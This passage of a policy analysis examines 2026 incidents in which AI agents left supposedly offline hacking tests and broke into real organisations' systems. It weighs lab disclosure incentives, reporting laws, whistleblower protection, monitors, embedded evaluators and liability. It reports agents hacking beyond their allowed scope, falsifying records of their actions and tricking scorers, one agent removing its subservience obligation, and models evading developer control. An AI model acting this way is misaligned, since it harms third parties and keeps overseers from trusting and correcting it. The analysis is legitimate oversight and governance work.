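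However, the attack may well have done OpenAI more harm than good. Jake Williams of the security firm IANS Research asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause turned out to be poor control of its test lab. Some of the publicity also helped competitors. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, partly because of Hugging Face's trouble with the commercial models.

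Publicity can still weaken a lab's reasons to be careful, even if an attack leaves the lab worse off overall. In the earlier invented example, a $20 million precaution makes a $500 million loss nine percentage points less likely. If the lab is certain to be caught and must bear half the loss, the precaution saves it an expected $22.5 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so the lab pays for it.

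Suppose the attack would also bring the lab new customers and investment worth $40 million. An escape would then cost it $210 million instead of $250 million. The precaution would save it only 9% of that, or $18.9 million, which is less than the precaution's price. A lab that considers only its own finances will now skip the precaution, even though it would still lose money from an escape and would never arrange one.

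In this example, publicity worth about $28 million is enough to make the lab drop the precaution, but it would have to be worth more than $250 million to give the lab a reason to stage an attack. So refuting the stunt theory doesn't remove the problem. Newton and Miles are very likely right that no sane company would want this kind of attention at this price, but a much smaller benefit could make a company less willing to pay for a better sandbox.

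The effect grows when the public accepts the lab's version of events. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps sell its products. Her example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced within days of the announcement. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. She argues that it addresses the problem of an overly powerful machine, whereas the attack showed that a company had disabled its own safeguards and exposed a third party to harm.

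She draws the contrast a little too sharply. The bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, and a faster way to stop the agents would have helped on 19 July, when responders took hours to begin shutting down the tests. But an off switch would not have helped from 9 to 13 July, when nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to switch off.

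## Why did outsiders learn of the attacks so late?

In several of the 2026 cases, outsiders learned late more because the lab hadn't noticed the attack than because it kept the attack secret. Labs often took months to discover an attack, and then had to decide whom to tell. The table separates these two steps for five cases. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Attack | Lab learned of it | Public learned of it | How it came out |
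|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | The victim published first; OpenAI came forward on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April or later | By 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic published |
| OpenAI: a real website | By 29 July | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI published |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | Late July | 5 August | The press reported it and Meta confirmed |
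| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The press asked and Google confirmed |

Google took about seven weeks to confirm its break-ins after learning of them, and it had been unaware of them for at least as long before that. Anthropic published within a week of discovering its break-ins, but the oldest one it described had happened about three months earlier.

Labs have little reason to search their old logs for attacks. The search is expensive, as OpenAI's review shows, and the only likely result is bad news. When Meta's case came out in August, Willison joked that Google's Gemini needed to catch up with the others. After Google confirmed its own break-ins, he announced that Gemini had caught up on "Felony Bench". Anyone who took this joke ranking seriously would think worst of the companies that had checked their logs.

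Anthropic searched its logs anyway after reading about Hugging Face. Irregular says it notified all the labs concerned in late July, just after Anthropic found its break-ins, so Anthropic's search may have led to the other labs' discoveries. If it did, Google learned what Gemini had done in May only because a competitor had searched its own logs.

### Google's seven weeks of silence

In a capture-the-flag exercise, Gemini had to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Irregular said the model should not have been able to get online, but the internet connection was open by mistake. Gemini got into systems at three real companies, one by guessing passwords and the other two by using credentials it had found in a public repository.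 Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

Google made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins, and it worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal approached it in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google believed the break-ins did not require public disclosure.

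Google gave two reasons. It said that Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised them as real, and that this was "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses means its developer did not want. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said, "In this case, the model acted appropriately," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

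Both reasons have some merit. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also recognised that it had broken into a real company during one of Irregular's exercises, and it carried on. If Google's description is accurate, Gemini behaved much better. The three companies also needed to know most urgently, and Google did not keep the matter from them.

But labs shouldn't use misalignment as the test for what to publish. The public also had an interest in knowing that a Google model had been online during a hacking exercise that was supposed to be offline, and that Google didn't find out for about two months. That failure would have been just as serious if the model had been aligned, because next time a model might not stop.

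Google also judged for itself that nothing was damaged. The news reports don't name the three companies, so outsiders can't ask them whether they agree. A human tester who guessed passwords until one worked would get into trouble even if they left straight afterwards, and the system's owner would normally judge how much the intrusion mattered.

By staying silent, Google even withheld evidence in its own favour. Researchers want to know why one model stops when it recognises a real target while another continues, and three cases of a model stopping would have helped them compare. In September Adkins said the events "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", a lesson Google could have drawn publicly in July.

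Constantin (2026), reporting for The Next Web in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the labs' separate announcements made one contractor's problem look like a series of unrelated breakouts. That suggested the four companies' models had become too capable to contain, whereas a single badly configured test environment suggests that the companies should supervise their supplier better. A joint statement at the end of July would have made the shared cause clear, and might have alarmed people less than the steady run of revelations did.

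Constantin is right about the shared cause, but it doesn't explain everything the models did. They used the same unexpected connection very differently. Gemini withdrew, for example, while Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The problem also wasn't confined to May, since the earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July took place in April.

Google's decision also shows the weakness of voluntary rules. On 16 September OpenAI published six further incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, and one involved an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This is better than waiting for strangers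 to find the traces, as happened with DseWiki and RubyGems. But a framework for disclosing misalignment covers only what the company calls misalignment, and the Gemini break-ins would not have qualified under Google's definition.

### What the law required in July 2026

When the attack on Hugging Face became known, no law in force required labs to tell the public about such failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of an attack may have to disclose it even though the lab whose model carried it out does not.

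KQED noted at the time that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had none. The warning was correct, because Gemini had broken into the three companies two months earlier, although Google probably didn't know it yet.

California's frontier AI law, known by its bill number SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. As KQED explains, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. As enacted, the law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

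- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

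A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of a listed type will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The listed types include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

According to KQED, the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because the attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is correct, but it rules out only the first three kinds of incident.

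The second reason is more doubtful. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to provoke deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking ability. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive their developer when they worked on falsifying the record of their actions and tricking the scorer. If the exclusion doesn't apply, whether OpenAI had to report this would depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law's wording leaves that open. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company, with no injuries, falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that hundreds of agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, and that the law lists both as dangers.

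A report under SB 53 would not have informed the public in any case, because the law exempts these reports from the state's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymised. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have fitted the case better. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which its sponsors had softened in response to industry objections. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but doesn't regard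 the work as finished.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, compared the attack to a food poisoning outbreak in which a lettuce producer withdrew its product while regulators were still investigating whether it was the source. Food companies and regulators act on suspicion because more people would get sick if they waited for proof. Under most of California's definition, by contrast, the duty to report begins only after someone has been hurt.

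The European Union and New York have reporting duties of their own.

| | California: SB 53 | European Union: AI Act | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026? | Yes | Yes, but without fines until 2 August 2026 | No; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents, mostly those with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Safety incidents, in a version that largely follows California's |
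| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A state office |

The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice adds firmer deadlines. Signatories should send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

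The Act comes closer to covering the attack on Hugging Face than California's law does, but OpenAI would have a defence under it too. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's research prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Lawyers could dispute whether Sol's involvement was enough for the Act to apply, and whether stolen credentials and rebuilt servers amount to serious harm to property. Google could make a stronger case that the Gemini break-ins were not serious enough to report.

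Under all three laws, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that it has happened, so the months in which Google didn't know about Gemini's break-ins would not have counted against it. A strict deadline can even make a lab less willing to look for incidents, since it must report each one it finds in time. A duty to report does little unless labs must also keep usable logs and check them regularly.

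### Punishing the attack without punishing the report

Labs will learn to keep quiet if regulators, courts and customers punish other labs for what they disclose, but forgiving everything a lab admits gives it less reason to prevent attacks. An example with invented figures shows how much a law can reduce this problem.

Suppose a lab discovers a break-in that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost the lab $50 million in fines, compensation and lost customers. If the lab stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out anyway, and the lab then pays the same $50 million. Silence therefore costs it only $5 million in expectation. A law can add a separate penalty for hiding the attack, but a lab that looks only at its own accounts will report only if

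chance of exposure × (cost of reporting + penalty for hiding) > cost of reporting.

The table shows how large the penalty for hiding must be before reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

| Cost of reporting | 10% chance of exposure | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $450 million | $117 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | $180 million | $47 million | $20 million |

Smaller penalties for prompt reports make reporting less expensive, and whistleblowers and inspections make exposure more likely. Together, these measures lower the penalty needed in this example from $450 million to $47 million.

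The discount for prompt reporting weakens deterrence less than its size suggests. Suppose a lab faces a $50 million penalty for an attack and another $200 million for hiding it, and the chance of exposure is 10%. Without a discount the lab stays silent, because silence costs it an expected $25 million (10% of $250 million) and reporting costs $50 million. If the discount cuts the penalty for the attack to $20 million, silence costs an expected $22 million (10% of $220 million), so the lab reports. Its expected loss per attack falls by a fifth, from $25 million to $20 million, but the victims and the authorities now hear about every attack the lab discovers.

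But a discount achieves nothing without the penalty for hiding, because silence would then cost only $2 million. American laws are weakest on this penalty. SB 53 as enacted caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be billions of dollars for a company of Google's size. A fine that large could change the decision, if the incident falls under the Act.

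American aviation has long used a bargain of this kind. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, a lab that promptly reported a break-in like Gemini's, where the model withdrew and the owners suffered no damage, might escape a fine. A lab whose agents had spent days inside Hugging Face would still be fined, but could pay less than if it had hidden the attack.

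The penalty should also be reduced more for a lab that discloses an attack before anyone asks. Anthropic could have kept its July findings to itself, since the two victims it had contacted by then had noticed nothing. If Google's confirmation in September had earned the same leniency, labs would learn that they can safely wait until a journalist asks. Disclosure should not reduce the compensation a lab owes, because the owner of a damaged system has the same repair bill however honest the lab was afterwards.

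No law can prevent the damage from bad headlines, which may be the greatest harm disclosure does to a company that depends on trust. Confidential reports avoid this problem but leave everyone else uninformed. A reasonable compromise would be a confidential report within days, an immediate warning to the victims and to other labs that use the same contractor or software, and publication after a fixed period. In the Irregular cases, the warning to other labs would have mattered most.

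### Insiders and the October dismissals

An attack that leaves no public trace usually becomes known only if the lab, the victim or an insider discloses it. The Information reported Meta's case before Meta confirmed it. Neither the law nor Google's own policy had made Google's case public, and Willison presumes that The Wall Street Journal had a tip about it.

SB 53, as enacted, protects some insiders who report problems. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

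These protections would have done little for someone who knew about Gemini's break-ins. Google had probably not violated SB 53, and three intrusions that ended without damage are hard to describe as a catastrophic danger. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. To make concealment riskier, it would have to protect whistleblowers who report any unauthorised access to a third party's systems, even if no one was hurt.

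A dispute at OpenAI in October showed why the list of recipients matters. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

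The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

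Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has good reasons to restrict some information, especially about security flaws it hasn't fixed, and an employee can break those restrictions while doing useful safety work. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers passed on, whether METR was entitled to receive it, and whether OpenAI had fired people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

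OpenAI's remaining staff may not know these things either. Even if the company had good grounds for dismissing three safety researchers, an employee who learns of an undisclosed attack will remember that they lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to speak up by stating in writing what its researchers may tell evaluators without asking permission.

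## Which rules governed the training and tests?

Several sets of rules applied to frontier models by June 2026. Most took effect when a lab released a model, and the labs enforced some of the most important ones themselves. An OpenAI engineer who worried about a hacking test that month could have gone to a manager, but hardly anyone outside the company had the power to stop the test. The table shows the rules as they stood in early July.

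| Rules | What they covered | Did they reach an unreleased model? | Who enforced them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Releases and major internal uses | Partly; strict limits on development began only at the "Critical" level | OpenAI's leaders, under a board committee |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the developer must follow | Yes, but only for catastrophic risks | The state's attorney general |
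| US government access | Voluntary checks before release | Only shortly before release | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models on the EU market or on their way there | Partly; pure research models are exempt | The EU's AI Office, from August |
| Contracts with testing contractors | Tests that the contractor ran or hosted | Yes | The lab and the contractor |

### The labs' own frameworks

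OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework mainly for deployment. The April 2025 version covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any major new agent for internal use. OpenAI can also examine a model during development if it expects severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at one company would do far less harm than that.

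If a model reaches the "High" level for hacking, OpenAI must protect against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment". Running tens of thousands of agents for days sounds large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. In unclear cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. It also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

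OpenAI warned in the framework that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitors "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But the chapter on testing sets no rules for isolating the machines. To measure a model's full ability, testers are told to use a version that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. In August 2026 OpenAI called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

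Since January, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI responded in May with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to released models and "in some cases internally" to models that might get around oversight. That description fits the July attack better, but the document's threshold for harm is about as high as the law's. OpenAI also lists crimes that would count as a loss of control if a model committed them on its own: murder, assault, extortion and theft. Hacking isn't on the list, although taking someone's credentials might count as theft.

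Anthropic had gone further in letting outsiders examine internal use. In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, inside or outside the company, was very low but not negligible. METR saw unredacted drafts and obtained more non-public evidence. But the review covered whether a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe, so it would not reveal an open internet connection at a contractor like Irregular.

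OpenAI also answers to a nonprofit, which kept control over safety decisions when the company restructured because state attorneys general insisted on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, argues that these terms cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training and testing after a partial repair. It sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. If the campaign is right about the terms, the nonprofit could have kept the hacking tests from resuming on 7 July, provided someone had told it about the outage.

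### Why release is the wrong trigger

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But those models were already finished, and nobody had a comparable procedure for models still in training.

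Private testers were in a similar position. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before deployment. But by July 2026, some testers had only days for work that used to take weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs grant this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". That makes it hard for testers to demand to inspect a lab's sandboxes.

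Checking a model at release made sense when the main danger came from users, who can't misuse a chatbot before they have it. But an agent can do damage as soon as it has a task and a network connection. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the problem. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking deeper access to the labs, but the facts support it. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking, so a check tied to release would never have happened.

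Rules that apply only when a model is released do not protect outside services during testing, and they can even add to the danger. To decide whether a model is safe to sell, a lab has to test how well it hacks with the safeguards off, so release rules may give the lab a reason to run more of these tests.

The EU's rules apply earlier in a model's life. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report to the AI Office before they put the model on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states more loosely that such assessment "may take place" during development. The AI Act's exemption for research models leaves another gap. The AI Office can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies are meant for models already on the market, and the office could not use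 them until 2 August.

### Who answers for a contractor's sandbox?

Only a contract could have set detailed rules for a hacking test. In the tests at Irregular, the lab supplied the model, lowered its safeguards and received records of what it did. Irregular, the contractor, supplied the machines, the network and the fictional targets. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) calls this a supply chain problem and warns companies that "outsourcing a security function does not outsource the risk".

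Either side could have prevented the break-ins. Irregular could have blocked outside traffic, and the labs could have refused to send a model until they saw proof that the machines were offline. The labs could also have read the records as they came in. Dividing the work made it easy for each side to assume the other had checked.

Two checks can be worse than one if each company relies on the other to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful check misses 10 in 100 open connections. If the lab and the contractor both check carefully and independently, only 1 in 100 gets through. But if each relies on the other and does a quick check that misses 40 in 100, then 16 in 100 get through, compared with 10 if one company had done the whole job carefully. A contract can prevent this by requiring one named company to prove that the machines are offline and letting the other cancel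 the test if it doesn't.

The labs' contracts with Irregular are not public, but OpenAI's promises on 4 August suggest what was missing or unclear. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop. It also promised clearer rules on who must report an incident to whom. Irregular is preparing a paper on good practice. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that a tester could follow every existing best practice and still "probably need new" ones.

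A contractor may also find it hard to insist on caution when the customer wants a more realistic test, because the work may go to a less cautious competitor. EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, received a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, which would require serious unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier lab dismissed the problem and told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. Canal didn't name the lab, and there is no sign that anyone ran the test that way.

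The tests at AISI show that a public tester doesn't solve the problem of divided control. AISI stopped its tests on 28 July, but OpenAI says it learned only on 3 August that its model had been involved, so for six days it could not look for the same behaviour in its own tests. The delay did no known harm, but in a worse case OpenAI might have needed to shut down other copies of the model at once.

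### OpenAI's monitors and stop controls

OpenAI has since changed its own rules more than any law has changed them. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. The most serious alarms go to the safety, security and research teams.

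The 30-minute limit for ruling out such an alarm matters more than the detectors, because staff must now show that an alarm is false to keep a run going. Under this rule, OpenAI would have expected the on-call staff to pause the flagged run on 27 June, since the alarm was real and they could not have ruled it out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends these safeguards from research to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has gone online. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. On 19 July, they took five and a half hours after the alarm to begin stopping the runs.

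The safeguards use extra computing power, and OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing cost of investigating the attack had reached $4 million to $15 million by early August. Such spending gives a lab more reason to prevent another attack, but that reason may weaken as the memory fades and a rival gets ahead.

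OpenAI also wants labs to write a safety case before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risky activity is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls the full standard "aspirational". To write a safety case, someone would have to state, for instance, why the agents can't reach the internet, and a reviewer could then test that claim. But a safety case gives little protection if the people who want the run to continue also decide whether the argument is good enough.

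Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks that securing the sandbox alone is a "losing battle". She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still have the same motives. OpenAI has also changed how it trains its models to behave, so it isn't relying on containment alone. If Cotra is right, a rule written around today's sandbox will need frequent revision, which a company can do more easily than a legislature.

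### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab and can see much of what its staff see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details from their reports but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

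Letting evaluators read internal logs would mainly raise a lab's chance of being caught, because a break-in would be harder to overlook or keep quiet. That chance can determine whether the lab considers a precaution worthwhile. The main drawbacks for the lab are the staff time required and the risk of leaks. The lab would also lose some control over when bad news comes out.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act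 for a government, and a bank can't send them away.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop a dangerous test. It can still tell the public things a lab has missed or left out, as its staff did when they corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the July attack. Doing so depends more on access than on authority. But an evaluator whose access can be withdrawn has a reason to be tactful, and the July investigators admitted that a similar worry had affected their drafting.

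OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four assessors, each with its own task.

METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. This work comes closest to addressing the gap that the July attack exposed. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how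 well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer quoted earlier as thezvi, thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work. He approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

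The conditions on Apollo's work show the limits on what such assessors can reveal. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager refused a request for better isolation. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no document proves it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Outsiders most lack evidence about management decisions in June and July, and this kind of evidence would be the hardest to publish.

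Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Neither lab has given its evaluators the power to stop a run. A lab could go further and still keep control by promising to pause a run whenever its evaluators report an open connection, and to publish its reasons if it carries on.

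### Amodei's plan and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

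He also thinks labs can push one another to behave better without a law. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, which gives this idea some support. But OpenAI then delivered less than he had promised, and labs competing with it for staff can't force it to do more. A legal duty could, and it would also protect a careful lab from losing customers to a rival that skips that work.

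Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan found little support outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". This means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford.

Parts of the plan could favor large companies. A compliance department that costs $100 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at a company with $1 billion. Anthropic already has evaluators, so the new duty would cost it less than it would cost a lab starting from nothing. The cost of monitoring, however, rises with the amount of computing a lab does. Congress could reduce the advantage for large companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Sacks's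 charge is a good reason to check who would pay for each rule, but it isn't evidence that the rules would fail to prevent attacks.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds it reasonable in principle to evaluate internal models before they help build their successors. But Lorica raises the more practical question of who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough. Little would change if the labs decided, while officials would need staff who understand the training, and labs can pay such people far more than a government can.

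The power to block training would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. To use it, officials would have had to know in May or June that OpenAI's agents were getting online, and even the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. A waiting period before the next model would not have made the existing sandboxes safer either. The more modest parts of the plan fit the 2026 attacks better. An auditor could have tried to get out of the sandbox before the tests began, and an embedded evaluator who heard about the May warning could have asked why training continued.

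OpenAI now supports legal requirements too. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for governments to require stronger safety and security across the industry. The company later proposed that labs should have to show that their safeguards work before building models that exceed agreed limits on ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a lab would pass the check. Those details would determine how much the rule would burden OpenAI.

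*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If that power applied only when a lab wanted to release a model, officials could not have used it against OpenAI's research model. The draft would also override state AI laws, so unless Congress added an equivalent duty, labs could lose their legal obligation in California to manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

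## Who is legally answerable when a model breaks in?

If an OpenAI employee had done what the company's agents did at Hugging Face, the employee would very likely face prosecution. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who made this point at a Senate hearing in late September. Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. But *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had brought criminal charges by 13 October. A nonprofit and the state of California have sued instead, using laws that depend less on what anyone at OpenAI intended.

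### Why hacking law fits badly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew at the time why the access was unauthorised. As far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, or knew before 20 July that the agents had accessed its systems.

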